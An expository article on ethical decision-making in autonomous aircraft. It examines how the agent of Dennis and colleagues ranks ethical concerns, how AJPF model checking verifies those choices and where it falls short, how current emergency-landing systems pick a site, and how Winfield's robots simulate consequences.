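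Existing aviation rules are another possible source of ethical criteria. In *Integrating civil unmanned aircraft operating autonomously in non-segregated airspace*, Dubot analysed aviation reference documents to identify such criteria for civil unmanned aircraft, as a basis for a first set of logical rules. One advantage of this approach is that the aviation world already accepts these documents. However, a document can list the things an aircraft should protect without ranking them.

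A recent proposal for British law does this. In *Aviation Autonomy*, the Law Commission of England and Wales (2026) makes a recommendation for one category of flights in which no remote pilot can intervene. Operators would be required to use aircraft that can avoid any risk of collision with crewed aircraft. The aircraft should also be able to discontinue a flight when continuing may endanger other aircraft, people, animals, the environment or property. This list resembles the general one from 2013, with the environment added. It omits the aircraft itself, which fits the aircraft's low rank in the runway scenario. The separate requirement for crewed aircraft could be taken as support for ranking them first, but the Commission does not rank the items. An instruction to discontinue the flight would not help on the runway, because an aircraft without brakes cannot simply stop.

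The Law Commission is clearer about who should be responsible for the result. It makes no formal recommendation yet for autonomous flights that carry passengers, but it thinks the operator should be legally responsible for overall safety. British law already makes an aircraft's owner, or a long-term lessee, pay for damage to third parties on the ground, even without fault. If a manufacturer delivered an aircraft with reversed ranks and it hit the staff member, the owner or lessee would probably have to pay first. A claim against the manufacturer would depend on the law of negligence and product liability, which the Commission thinks needs review because of advances in AI. Owners therefore have a financial reason to check the ranks themselves, although liability alone does not settle whether a person on the runway should rank below a manned aircraft.

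## An intruder that keeps coming: trying plans in turn and checking every outcome

The agent had to choose only once in the brake failure, but in the second scenario that Dennis and colleagues prepared, it must choose repeatedly because its first choices fail. The unmanned aircraft is cruising through civil airspace when another aircraft approaches head on. The Rules of the Air require both to turn right. The agent turns right, but the other aircraft does not, and the agent's traffic sensor still detects it straight ahead. The intruder may be malicious, or its pilot may be new and badly trained.

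All the agent's programmed plans obey the Rules of the Air, so they could only make it turn right again. It therefore asks the ethical planner for alternatives. Four concerns apply while the aircraft is avoiding a collision:

- *φ*₁: do not break the rule about turning right (rank 2)
- *φ*₂: do not break the 500-foot rule (rank 2)
- *φ*₃: do not collide with objects on the ground (rank 3)
- *φ*₄: do not collide with aircraft (rank 4)

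The planner returns three plans:

| Plan | Concerns at risk | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | Turn-right rule | 2 |
| Make an emergency landing | 500-foot rule, objects on the ground, aircraft | 2, 3 and 4 |
| Return to base | Aircraft | 4 |

The agent turns left, because breaking the turn-right rule is the least serious breach among the available plans. The intruder matches this turn too. Both remaining plans risk a collision with an aircraft, but landing also risks flying too low and hitting something on the ground. The agent therefore returns to base and escapes the intruder.

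The label on the left turn looks incomplete because it omits the risk of collision. When two aircraft meet head on and both turn right, as the rule requires, they move apart. If the agent turns left and the intruder obeys the rule late, both move to the same side and may collide. Dennis and colleagues do not explain why the return to base risks a collision and the left turn does not. Completing the labels did not change the agent's choice in the brake failure, but it would here. With the risk of collision added, the left turn would have breaches of ranks 2 and 4, so the agent would return to base first.

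### How the agent recognises a failed plan

When the sensor reports an intruder head on, the agent changes its flight phase from cruising to emergency avoidance and adopts the goal of avoiding a collision. Its ordinary plan for this goal is to request a route to the right, wait for the route, follow it, and then pause for a set time while the turn takes effect. One belief rule determines whether the plan has worked:

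B avoid_collision :- ~B das(intruder, headOn)

Here "das" is the detect-and-avoid sensor, ":-" means "if" and "~" means "not". The agent believes it has avoided a collision whenever it does not believe an intruder is approaching head on. If the sensor report disappears, the agent has achieved its goal and goes back to cruising. If the report is still there after the pause, the plan has failed.

This is a crude test of safety. If an intruder turned and approached from the side, it would no longer be head on, so the printed program would resume cruising. The listing is abridged, and a working aircraft would also need rules for other directions.

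The pause matters because the sensor will still report the intruder just after the turn begins. Without the pause, the agent could abandon a good plan before it had time to work. However, each of the planner's three plans, as printed, contains only an instruction to follow a route, with no pause. An agent that ran them as printed might order a left turn and then, almost immediately, a return to base. Perhaps the flight control system does the waiting, or perhaps the researchers left the step out of the listing.

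Pausing also uses time that the aircraft may not have. The earlier study of the simulated aircraft VEC123 considered sensor ranges of up to 20,000 feet. At a combined speed of, for example, 300 knots, two aircraft flying straight at each other would cover that distance in about 40 seconds. In that time the agent would have to turn right, wait, call the planner, turn left, wait again and start its return.

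### Why a running total would not help

After a plan fails, the agent compares the remaining plans by their own labels and never adds up the breaches from successive attempts. By the end of the scenario, the aircraft has broken the turn-right rule and then risked a collision by returning to base. Returning immediately would have risked only the collision. By the agent's own method of counting breaches at each rank, the two attempts together are worse than the return alone.

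A running total would not have changed the agent's decision after the left turn failed, because the past breaches would count equally against both remaining plans. Let *h*(*r*) be the number of past breaches of rank *r*, and let *n*₁(*r*) and *n*₂(*r*) be the numbers that two remaining plans would add. Then:

*n*₁(*r*) + *h*(*r*) < *n*₂(*r*) + *h*(*r*) exactly when *n*₁(*r*) < *n*₂(*r*)

Past wrongs therefore do not affect how the agent ranks its remaining plans. To take successive wrongs into account, the agent would have to compare whole sequences of attempts before starting the first. It would also need an estimate of how likely each attempt was to fail, which the planner's labels do not contain.

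Trying the least serious breach first is still reasonable if it has a fair chance of working and little is lost when it fails. A successful left turn would have spared the aircraft the riskier return. But the agent would also try the left turn first if it had one chance in a hundred of working. If the planner offered ten minor breaches and one serious one, the agent would try all ten minor ones first, while the intruder got closer and possibly made the last plan more dangerous than it was at the start. The agent requests new plans only after it has run out of old ones, so when it returns to base, it is relying on a label the planner assigned before the left turn.

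### How AJPF runs the agent

One simulated flight shows what the agent does when the intruder matches two turns. To find out how the agent chooses when the intruder behaves differently, Dennis and colleagues used Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), a model checker for agent programs. AJPF extends Java PathFinder, which checks Java programs.

AJPF runs the agent's own program instead of a separately written model of it. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, count this as an advantage because the checked code is the code the agent will use in operation. The check also happens before operation, so it does not slow the agent down.

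Fisher and Dennis's tutorial *Verifiable Autonomy* explains how Java PathFinder works. Java programs run on a virtual machine, a program that carries out their instructions. Java PathFinder uses a modified virtual machine that records every choice so that it can backtrack. A component called a listener follows each run and compares it with a description of the runs that would violate the property.

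The tutorial gives a small example. A program picks *x* at random from 1, 2, 3 and 4, then moves it one step at a time towards 2. The property is ◇(*x* = 2), where ◇ means "eventually". A violating run would be one in which *x* never equals 2. The program has four possible runs:

- 2
- 1, 2
- 3, 2
- 4, 3, 2

All of them reach 2, so none matches the description of a violating run and the property holds.

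An agent's possible runs differ mainly because the world can behave in different ways. For the check, programmers replace the real sensors with a small program that generates sensor reports at random. In the intruder scenario, the other aircraft could appear or disappear at any point. If it disappeared after a manoeuvre, that manoeuvre had worked; otherwise, the agent had to try another. The check therefore covered every combination of success and failure among the three plans.

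Users write the properties in linear temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "eventually". AJPF adds five operators for agents:

| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| B(*a*, *f*) | Agent *a* believes *f* |
| G(*a*, *f*) | Agent *a* has the goal *f* |
| I(*a*, *f*) | Agent *a* intends to achieve *f* |
| P(*f*) | An agent could perceive *f* in the environment |
| A(*a*, *f*) | The last action was agent *a* doing *f* |

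For instance, a user could require that a search robot believes it should leave an area only if it also believes that it has found its target or that the area is empty. This property concerns the robot's decision, so it would still hold if a faulty camera made the robot wrongly believe the area was empty. Fisher and Dennis describe the method as verifying what a system chooses to do given its beliefs, rather than its effect on the world.

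The check models the intruder only as a sensor report that can be present or absent, with no position or speed. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* uses the term *reality gap* for the difference between a model of the surroundings and the real world, which it warns can cause an autonomous system to fail. It also offers some evidence that crude models are useful. Sotiropoulos and colleagues could reproduce all but one of 33 bugs from a robot's field test in a low-fidelity simulation. However, that simulation still modelled a robot moving through its surroundings, while the intruder check includes no movement.

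### The four properties

None of AJPF's operators refers to ethics, so Dennis and colleagues made the Ethan agent store extra beliefs while it ran. These record which plans apply, which the agent has tried for its goal, and which concerns each plan breaches. When the agent selects a plan that breaches a concern *φ*, it adds the belief concern(*φ*).

The researchers then wrote belief rules that combine these facts. In plain words, for a plan *P* and a list of concerns *L*, the rules are:

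- **untried_plan(*P*):** *P* applies and the agent has not tried it.
- **an_ethic_in(*P*, *L*):** *P* breaches at least one concern in *L*.
- **untried_plan_not_violates(*L*):** at least one untried plan breaches nothing in *L*.
- **others_violate(*L*):** there is no such plan, so every untried plan breaches something in *L*.

With these rules, they could state four properties:

□(B concern(*φ*₁) → B others_violate([*φ*₁, *φ*₂, *φ*₃, *φ*₄]))

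□(B concern(*φ*₂) → B others_violate([*φ*₂, *φ*₃, *φ*₄]))

□(B concern(*φ*₃) → B others_violate([*φ*₃, *φ*₄]))

□(B concern(*φ*₄) → B others_violate([*φ*₄]))

Each property begins with a breach by the selected plan and restricts what the untried plans may be like:

| If the selected plan... | then every untried plan... |
|---|---|
| breaks the turn-right rule | breaches at least one of the four concerns |
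| breaks the 500-foot rule | breaks that rule too, or risks hitting an object on the ground or an aircraft |
| risks hitting an object on the ground | risks hitting an object on the ground or an aircraft |
| risks hitting an aircraft | also risks hitting an aircraft |

AJPF confirmed all four. The property for the 500-foot rule is slightly stricter than the ranking requires, because its list omits the turn-right rule, which has the same rank. Suppose one plan's only violation was flying too low and another's was turning the wrong way. The ranking treats them as equally ethical, but an agent that chose the low one first would fail the check. This makes no difference in the intruder scenario, where the only plan that flies too low is the emergency landing.

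The lists name the concerns themselves, so they record the intended order separately from the ranks in the agent's program. Checking against them could expose ranks entered backwards, like those in the printed program for the brake failure. With reversed ranks, the agent would return to base before trying the left turn, and the property about collisions with aircraft would fail. The check would miss the error only if whoever wrote the lists had copied the order from the faulty program.

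### A wrong order that passes

Dennis and colleagues conclude that if the chosen plan breaches a concern, every other available plan breaches one at least as serious. The four properties support this conclusion. But in the paper's summary they make a stronger claim, that the agent acts unethically only "if the rest of the actions available to it are even less ethical". The intruder scenario shows how the two claims differ.

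The agent could try the three plans in six different orders. Dennis and colleagues do not list them, but their belief rules are simple enough to apply to each order by hand:

| Order of attempts if each one fails | Do all four properties hold? |
|---|---|
| Left turn, return to base, landing | Yes |
| Left turn, landing, return to base | Yes |
| Return to base, left turn, landing | No |
| Return to base, landing, left turn | No |
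| Landing, left turn, return to base | No |
| Landing, return to base, left turn | No |

The four properties rule out an emergency landing or an early return to base while the left turn is untried, because both risk a collision with an aircraft and the left turn is labelled as having no such risk.

Suppose the left turn fails and the agent makes an emergency landing before trying to return to base. The landing breaches *φ*₂, *φ*₃ and *φ*₄. The only untried plan is the return, which breaches *φ*₄. All four properties hold because *φ*₄ appears in every list. But the agent has made the wrong choice, since both plans breach rank 4 and the landing has two further breaches. A faulty agent could therefore pass the check and still land on whatever was below it when it might have returned to base.

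The four properties miss this mistake because, taken together, they compare only the worst breach of each plan. When the worst breaches are equally serious, the ranking then compares the less serious ones.

The property about collisions with aircraft is enough to reject all four failing orders. The properties about the 500-foot rule and objects on the ground apply only when the agent selects the landing. A correct agent lands last, when it has no untried plans left to compare, so these two properties are then trivially true. The property about the turn-right rule would detect a different mistake, turning left while a harmless plan was still available.

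None of this suggests that the prototype chose wrongly. Dennis and colleagues report that it tried the left turn and then the return, and they write that "further similar properties" can establish that the agent always chooses the most ethical option. They do not print any, but one that would close this gap is:

□((B concern(*φ*₃) ∧ B concern(*φ*₄)) → B others_violate([*φ*₃]))

Here ∧ means "and". If the selected plan risks hitting both an object on the ground and an aircraft, every untried plan must also risk hitting an object on the ground. An agent that left landing until last would pass, but one that landed before trying the return would fail, because the return does not risk hitting an object on the ground.

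A longer policy could require many such properties, since ten concerns can be breached in 1,023 different combinations of one or more. Where several concerns share a rank, the correct choice also depends on how many of them each plan breaches, and the printed belief rules have no way to count breaches. Verifying the comparison procedure separately would probably be easier, since it is a short piece of code that takes two lists of breaches and determines which is worse.

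Even a complete set of properties would depend on correct labels. Dennis and colleagues state the result more carefully in the summary of their 2016 journal article than they did in 2013, saying that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs".

### Fifty-four states

Checking each of the four properties took 21 to 25 seconds and covered 54 model states, on a 3.06 GHz iMac with 4 GB of memory. There were probably so few states because the agent had only a few plans, the outside world consisted of one intruder that was either there or not, and Java PathFinder combines unimportant program steps into a single state.

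Checking a larger agent can take much longer. The complete check of VEC123's fuel property covered 365 states, about seven times as many as in the intruder scenario, and took almost two hours, roughly 300 times as long. The programs and properties differed, so this comparison does not measure how the method scales, but it shows that the number of states alone does not reliably predict the time required.

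Fisher and Dennis write that checks in AJPF generally take minutes or hours, whereas checkers that work on a model of a program, such as Spin and NuSMV, take seconds. AJPF is slower partly because its modified virtual machine is itself a Java program and has to run on an ordinary virtual machine. Random surroundings add to the work, since ten independent yes-or-no facts about the world can combine in 1,024 ways at each moment.

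Dennis and colleagues called their verification preliminary and left open how well it would scale. They were also unhappy about adding beliefs and belief rules solely for the check, since these can affect how the program runs. For example, a programmer might accidentally write a plan whose guard depends on one of the extra beliefs. Removing the beliefs before a flight would avoid this, but then the aircraft would run a different program from the one the researchers had checked. They considered a more expressive property language the better solution, but it was beyond the scope of their work.

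### Verification of BDI agents since 2013

The later tutorial by Fisher and Dennis still lists only the five operators, none of which refers to ethical concerns or untried plans. However, the public MCAPL software includes the ethical version of Gwendolen alongside AJPF.

Researchers continue to use AJPF for small, critical agents. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) applies it to a wheeled robot that inspects nuclear waste stores. Ordinary navigation software, which has not been formally verified, drives the robot. A separate Gwendolen agent with a single plan monitors the robot's distance from obstacles and orders it to stop if one comes within 5 centimetres.

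The safety requirement is that the robot must stop *immediately*, but AJPF cannot express explicit times. Benjumea and colleagues therefore checked a weaker property:

□(B too_close → ◇B stopped)

This requires only that whenever the agent believes it is too close to an obstacle, it will eventually believe it has stopped. A robot that hit the obstacle and stopped a minute later could satisfy it. This limitation would matter for an aircraft with 40 seconds to avoid an intruder, because AJPF could confirm that the agent eventually tries the right plan but not that it does so in time.

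The belief that the robot has stopped is also weak evidence. The agent's plan adds this belief right after ordering the robot to stop, without waiting for confirmation from the wheels. In the published extract of the test environment's code, the random generator can report that the robot has stopped but never that it is too close to something. If the full code did not supply that report elsewhere, the agent would never believe it was too close, and the property would hold trivially.

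Benjumea and colleagues also used Dafny, a programming language with built-in support for proofs, to prove that a stop order overrides the navigation software in a model of the code that connects the two. They then tested the system in simulation and in a laboratory, where they moved obstacles into the robot's path, and the robot stopped every time. They add that stopping may be unsafe if the robot is next to a hazard. An aircraft with an intruder ahead cannot stop.

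One way to speed up a check is to first remove the parts of the agent's program that cannot affect the property being checked. A 2009 method of this kind reduced the time for one property by 61 percent. A reduction of that size would shorten a two-hour check to about 47 minutes. *Slicing Agent Programs for more Efficient Verification* proposes an improved version of the method for Gwendolen programs, but leaves a formal proof of its correctness to future work.

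Another approach is to hand the search to a faster checker. According to *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024), the first significant work on model checking BDI programs did this by translating them into the input language of Spin. AJPF avoids that translation by running the agent program directly, but it is slower. In *Efficient Model Checking with Semantically-Equivalent Models for vGOAL*, Yang and Holvoet (2025) try to keep both advantages for programs written in vGOAL, a language for programming autonomous decisions. Their software uses the same code that runs a vGOAL program to work out all the states the program can reach, then passes the result to the model checker NuSMV.

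Yang and Holvoet's main improvement is to store the transitions out of each state, so that the software does not recalculate them when it returns to that state. The time to build the model used to grow with the number of goals multiplied by the number of states, and now grows only with the number of states. In 30 scenarios with up to three delivery robots, the new version was always faster than the old one. Extra robots enlarged the model more than extra goals did, and beyond a certain point further goals did not enlarge it at all. Yang and Holvoet describe frameworks such as MCAPL as inefficient, but they measured the improvement against their own earlier version, so their results do not show how much faster the method is than AJPF. Using the method would also require rewriting the aircraft's agent in vGOAL.

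In *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, Ghosh and Smith (2025) built a prototype that models an autonomous system's actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden and then model checks the result. These categories separate acceptable actions from unacceptable ones, but they do not by themselves determine which of two forbidden actions is worse.

Mathematical proof could avoid the search through states. Xu, Rivière and colleagues argue in *Encoding BDI Syntax with Theories in Event-B* (2026) that as agents become more complex, the number of states still grows too fast for model checking to handle well. Earlier proof-based work covered simple BDI languages in which plans contain only actions and cannot set further goals. Xu and colleagues use Event-B, a formal method based on proof, to represent a fuller language called Can, in which agents can pursue several things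 at once and recover from failed plans. So far they have represented the syntax of Can programs but not how the programs run. Their method can check whether an agent's beliefs imply a given condition, but it cannot yet prove which plan the agent will try after another has failed.

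## Low fuel and three bad landing sites: what a ranking can and cannot weigh

The third emergency that Dennis and colleagues prepared begins with a warning that the aircraft is low on fuel. The agent tries to land. If it cannot find a safe site, it calls the ethical planner, which returns three poor ones:

| Landing site | Concerns at risk | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Field with overhead power lines | Critical infrastructure, objects on the ground, 500-foot rule, own aircraft | 4, 3, 2 and 1 |
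| Field with people | People, 500-foot rule | 5 and 2 |
| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure, 500-foot rule | 4 and 2 |

The agent compares the sites from the worst rank downwards:

1. At rank 5, only the field with people has a breach, so it is the worst of the three.
2. At rank 4, the field with power lines and the road have one breach each, so they tie.
3. At rank 3, the field with power lines has a breach and the road has none, so the agent lands on the road.

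Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, summarises the method as choosing a plan that violates the fewest concerns. An agent that did only that would have no reason to prefer the empty road to the field full of people, because landing on either involves two breaches.

The ranking is needed for only one judgement here, that people matter more than critical infrastructure. The road would come ahead of the power lines without it, since the road breaches two of the four concerns that the power lines breach and no others. If somebody entered the ranks backwards, as in the printed program for the brake failure, the road would still beat the power lines, but the agent would land among the people.

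The choice also depends on the road being empty. If the planner noticed a car and added a risk to people, landing on the road would involve breaches of ranks 5, 4 and 2, and the agent would choose the power lines.

### Two ways to check the choice

In 2013 the researchers verified only the intruder scenario. Dennis and Fisher describe a later check of the emergency landing, also by model checking. This check added a fourth site, an empty field where landing breaches no ethical principle, and varied which of the four sites were available. It confirmed that the aircraft lands on the road only if no empty field is available.

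Four sites that may each be present or absent give 15 combinations with at least one site. Under the 2013 ranks, the agent should choose as follows:

| Site chosen | Number of combinations |
|---|---|
| Empty field | 8 |
| Empty public road | 4 |
| Field with power lines | 2 |
| Field with people | 1 |

The property about the road is easy to satisfy, because even an agent with reversed ranks would prefer the empty field. A stricter property is that the aircraft lands among people only if it has no other site. With reversed ranks, the agent would land among people in four of the 15 combinations instead of one. Dennis and Fisher end their description of what they checked with "and so on", so they may well have checked a property like this.

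This account uses four general concerns (people, animals, the aircraft itself and property) instead of the five in the 2013 policy. The road and the power lines both fall under property, so they tie, and the agent has no ethical reason to prefer the road. The 2013 policy breaks the tie because it lists objects on the ground separately from critical infrastructure.

In her 2021 talk, Dennis described another check, which used anonymous plans labelled only with the concerns they violated. The model checker tried every combination of labels to see whether the agent always selected the least unethical plan. She gave no figures, but the number of cases grows quickly. With five concerns, each plan has 32 possible labels, so three plans have 32,768 possible combinations.

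Anonymous plans help find faults in the comparison because they include cases that no hand-written planner returned. For example, if two concerns shared a rank, the check could expose the "exactly one" fault in the printed definition. But the check cannot determine whether people should rank above power lines.

The check with named sites can reveal a bad ranking, because people can compare each choice with the one they wanted, but it covers only the sites somebody thought of. Dennis and Fisher therefore separate checks that the reasoning works as designed from checks that people have identified the right rules.

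### One person or fifty

Dennis and colleagues consider only whether a plan violates a concern, not to what degree. Suppose the aircraft can reach two fields, one with one person in it and the other with fifty. Landing in either field violates both the concern about people and the 500-foot rule, so the two plans tie and the agent may choose the field with fifty people.

A small difference elsewhere makes the result worse. Suppose the field with one person also has a shed that the aircraft might hit:

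| Landing site | People at risk | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Field with one person and a shed | 1 | 5, 3 and 2 |
| Field with a crowd | 50 | 5 and 2 |

The agent now has to choose the crowd. The plans tie at rank 5, and the shed decides the matter at rank 3.

It is hard to see why the shed should count here and the other 49 people should not, though some philosophers might object that numbers don't settle such questions. Dennis and Fisher cite Philippa Foot's problem of the runaway trolley, which will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one, and note that people disagree about the correct answer to many such problems. But Foot was interested in the difference between acting and failing to act, and in the role of intention. Neither helps to choose between the fields, because the aircraft has to come down in one of them and neither landing is meant to hurt anyone.

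The people who write the policy could split the concern by number of people. If "do not endanger more than ten people" had rank 6, the planner would reject the site with the crowd. But endangering eleven people would still count the same as endangering fifty, and every extra band adds a concern for the planner to label and somebody to check.

Another remedy is to compare the number of people at risk first and consider property only when those numbers are equal. This keeps the strict priority of people over property, so one can object to ignoring numbers without rejecting that priority.

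Measuring degree more finely has a drawback. Suppose the planner estimated the damage to critical infrastructure at £20,000 for the road and £19,900 for the power lines. An agent that compared these amounts at rank 4 would choose the power lines to save £100, without ever considering the objects on the ground. Precise estimates rarely tie exactly, so the lower ranks would hardly ever affect the choice. They do affect it in the 2013 scenario because all damage to critical infrastructure counts as equal there.

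### Should many small harms outweigh a large one?

Under the 2013 rule, no number of lesser breaches outweighs one greater breach. If one landing would bruise a person's arm, and another would cut off a town's electricity, crush several parked vehicles and destroy the aircraft, the agent chooses the second. The first involves a breach of rank 5, while the second involves only breaches of ranks 4, 3 and 1.

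Many people would accept the bruise to avoid the power cut. A defender of the ranking could answer that a power cut may also hurt people, for instance in a hospital, and that the planner should label it as a risk to people. The agent would then choose the bruise, but the planner would have to decide how far to follow the consequences of each landing.

The alternative is to give each breach a weight and add the weights up. If *w*(*r*) is the weight of a breach of rank *r* and *n*(*r*) is the number of such breaches in a plan, the plan's score is:

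Score = Σ *w*(*r*) × *n*(*r*)

The agent would choose the lowest score. The obvious shortcut is to use the ranks themselves as weights, but this gives a poor result:

| Landing site | Sum of the ranks | Sum with weights 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Field with power lines | 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 | 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 |
| Field with people | 5 + 2 = 7 | 16 + 2 = 18 |
| Empty public road | 4 + 2 = 6 | 8 + 2 = 10 |

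The aircraft would choose the road either way. If the road were unavailable, adding the ranks would make it land in the field with people, because the ranks of the four lesser breaches at the third site add up to more than the rank of the risk to people.

The weights in the last column double at each rank, so each is larger than all the smaller ones combined. Lesser breaches can therefore never add up to a greater one, and the weights reproduce the strict order exactly. This works because the policy has one concern at each rank and a plan can breach it only once. If the agent also counted how many power lines it might bring down, two of them would weigh 16, as much as the risk to people. Somebody would then have to decide how many downed power lines are as bad as putting a person at risk.

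Strict priority avoids that question, which is a large part of its appeal. People need to agree only on an order of priority. They can also predict, without any arithmetic, that the agent will never choose a site labelled as a risk to people when it has one without that label. Yes-or-no labels also help with certification, the main motive of Dennis and colleagues, because they suit a model checker, whereas quantities such as the number of people in a field would have to be simplified first.

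One of Nallur's reasons to be careful with numbers concerns a robot whose programmers gave large negative values to breaches of its ethical rules. He calls its sense of ethics extremely fragile, because a small change in the code, even a typo, could reverse its priorities. The reversed ranks in the runway listing show that a ranking can go wrong in the same way. A ranking is still sturdier than a set of weights in one way, because only the order of its numbers matters. If someone typed 50 instead of 5 for the concern about people, people would still come first, but the same slip in a weight could change many decisions.

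His other reason is that no known ethical governor could work out whether a response is proportional. He is discussing military force, but a civil aircraft would face a similar shortage of information. To weigh a landing properly, the planner would have to estimate how many people are in the field and how badly each might be hurt, in the short time before the fuel runs out.

The case for weighing harms is that amounts plainly matter, and a strict order compares them too, because it treats any breach concerning people as worse than the loss of all the property in the world. People do not act as if that were true. They drive to work and build power lines, although both sometimes injure somebody. The problem gets worse when a label marks only a risk, since a very slight risk to one person then outranks the certain loss of a town's electricity.

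A mixture seems better than either extreme. In an emergency with a few possible sites, strict priority of people over property is easy to defend and prevents the mistake of adding up ranks. The agent should also count the people at risk, at least roughly, because simplicity doesn't justify a rule that endangers fifty people to spare a shed. Counting people doesn't solve the problem of the bruised arm, but a separate, lower rank for minor injuries would, if the planner could predict how serious an injury would be.

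### How current systems choose a landing site

Published descriptions of current emergency landing systems contain no explicit ranking of ethical concerns like the 2013 ranking. The main system in service combines fixed rules with a weighted score. Research systems use risk scores or use an AI model to assess each site from images.

The system in service is Autoland, made by the avionics company Garmin. It takes over a small aircraft when the pilot is incapacitated. Someone on board can activate it by pressing a button, or it activates automatically if the pilot stops responding. Daleo (2026) reports in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* that it was the first certified system able to land an aircraft in an emergency without human help, and that it was first certified in May 2020. More than 15 aircraft models now offer it, according to *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500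 Aircraft* (Walsh, 2026).

According to Twin & Turbine's *Garmin Autoland*, the system chooses an airport by weighting many criteria, including fuel on board, runway length, weather, terrain and airspace. It ranks the available choices and selects the most suitable within 0.8 seconds. Garmin's test pilots reviewed its decisions until they agreed they would have made the same ones.

Some criteria work more like the aircraft agent's soft constraints. Piper, which makes one of the aircraft, prefers runways of at least 5,000 feet but accepts 4,500 feet if there is no other choice. The software also avoids the main airports in the busiest class of American airspace unless one of them is the only suitable option.

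Other rules are fixed. Franklin (2021), in *Emergency Autoland*, an article for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, explains that the system considers only airports with a published satellite-guided approach. It also avoids prohibited airspace everywhere, but not restricted or dangerous areas.

These choices involve ethics, even though nobody has written them down as ethical rules. For example, keeping an aircraft without a working pilot away from a crowded airport protects other people. But that protection is one of many considerations in a scoring system, and the aircraft's manufacturer sets the weights. A passenger or someone living near the airport could not easily see which considerations come first, though they could with a ranked list.

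The purpose is also different. Garmin's engineers first aimed to save only the people on board, and later the aircraft as well. The people an unmanned aircraft might hurt are on the ground or in other aircraft.

Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft lost cabin pressure over Colorado with two pilots and no passengers on board. The system switched itself on, and the pilots put on oxygen masks and decided to leave it in control. SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'* quotes the operator as saying they were ready to take over if it malfunctioned. *За първи път автопилот самостоятелно приземи самолет*, from the Bulgarian national broadcaster BNT, reports that Autoland chose the airport based on distance and runway length. The aircraft landed safely near Denver. As of October 2026, Daleo knew of no other real activation, so there is little evidence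 of how the weights perform in harder cases.

The low-fuel scenario is one such case, and Autoland is not built for it. Franklin warns that the system may not work if the aircraft runs out of fuel or has mechanical problems. Autoland also chooses only among airports, and if it finds none, it normally flies straight and level and keeps searching. The 2013 agent would be comparing fields and roads at that point.

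### Risk scores and AI models

Researchers have long used scores to choose emergency landing sites. *A fuzzy based site selection framework for emergency landings of commercial aircraft* describes earlier work that mostly ranked airfields by characteristics such as runway length and crosswind, without considering the whole flight path. The planner in *Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning* (2026) also considers the path. It looks for a route to the landing site with the highest utility and scores the risk of flying through busy airspace on the way.

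That risk score is measured in seconds, weighted by the risk level of the airspace, so flying for 79.8 seconds at a level of 1 counts the same as flying for 159.6 seconds at a level of 0.5. The 2013 ranking rules out this kind of trade-off. In one simulated emergency near Washington's Reagan National Airport, the planner's search found a path with a risk of 0.04 seconds, while a simpler geometric method found one with 79.8. In another case the search did worse, with 39.6 seconds against the geometric method's 11.8. The score makes such differences easy to see, but its meaning depends on the risk levels that someone assigned to the airspace.

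Drones are closer to the 2013 aircraft, because they have nobody on board and can land almost anywhere. *Vision-Based Risk Aware Emergency Landing for UAVs in Complex Urban Environments* (2025) tested software that picks a low-risk landing zone from camera images of a city. It had lower risk and kept further from obstacles than a drone that chose its landing position at random. Random choice is a modest standard for comparison, and the test does not show how the software would choose between two zones that both contained people.

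Other researchers use AI models that interpret both images and text. *A Multimodal Large Language Model-Driven Framework for Context-Aware UAV Emergency Landing Site* (2026) gives such a model satellite images of possible sites and information about what is nearby. One test question sets the time at nine on a Thursday morning and mentions a football match in the area. The model sorts the sites into suitable, unsuitable and other, and writes a justification for each. It can therefore recognise that a flat, open space may be full of people, which a sensor that measures only the shape of the ground would miss. But the three categories do not determine which of two unsuitable sites is worse, the problem the 2013 ranking addressed.

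*Drones that Think on their Feet* (2025) tested a similar model by having it judge landing sites for a drone that had to land suddenly. The drone landed safely on an open rooftop in 15 of 20 runs. It also landed on two rooftops cluttered with ventilation equipment and on two highways. The researchers concluded that they should encode a larger difference in risk between flat roads and flat rooftops. An explicit ranking would encode that difference, and engineers could check the ranking before a flight.

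In the remaining run, the model mistook some pipes for birds and rejected a clear rooftop to protect them. It had already turned down several good sites, and after ten rounds the program forced a landing. A ranking would not have corrected that mistake. But if every other site had put people at risk, an agent with the 2013 ranking would have landed on the roof anyway, because harming people ranks as worse than harming animals.

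## Robots that simulate the consequences before they rank the options

The aircraft agent receives each plan with a list of the concerns it raises, which the researchers wrote by hand for the prototype. A working aircraft would need a way to produce these lists by predicting what each plan might damage. Alan Winfield and his colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory have built small robots that predict simple physical harms by simulating each possible action before choosing one.

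### A simulator inside the robot

In *Towards an ethical robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) used small wheeled robots called e-pucks. They gave one a *consequence engine*, a program that simulates the robot, its surroundings and anyone moving nearby. The engine tries the robot's possible next actions one at a time in simulation and records how each would turn out for the robot and for the others. It then sends recommendations to the robot's ordinary controller.

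Suppose a robot and a person are both heading towards a hole that only the robot has detected. If the robot turns right, it will bump into the person and stop them. The engine scores an outcome as 0 if it is safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall:

| Robot's action | Score for the robot | Score for the person |
|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |
| Turn left | 0 | 10 |
| Go straight on | 10 | 10 |
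| Turn right | 4 | 4 |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action that is least bad for the person. In this case it turns right to rescue the person, which a simple ban on collisions would have prevented.

Winfield (2014) describes the tests in *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*. A second e-puck played the person, and the hole was a marked area that this e-puck could not detect. In every test, the first robot rescued the second by coming close enough to trigger its collision avoidance, which turned it away from the hole.

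The researchers then added a third e-puck to represent a second person in danger. They gave the robot no rule for choosing between the two, partly because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should decide such a rule. In 33 runs, the robot saved one person 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. It had enough time to save at least one, but it sometimes started towards one person, detected the other and changed course, and was then too late to save either.

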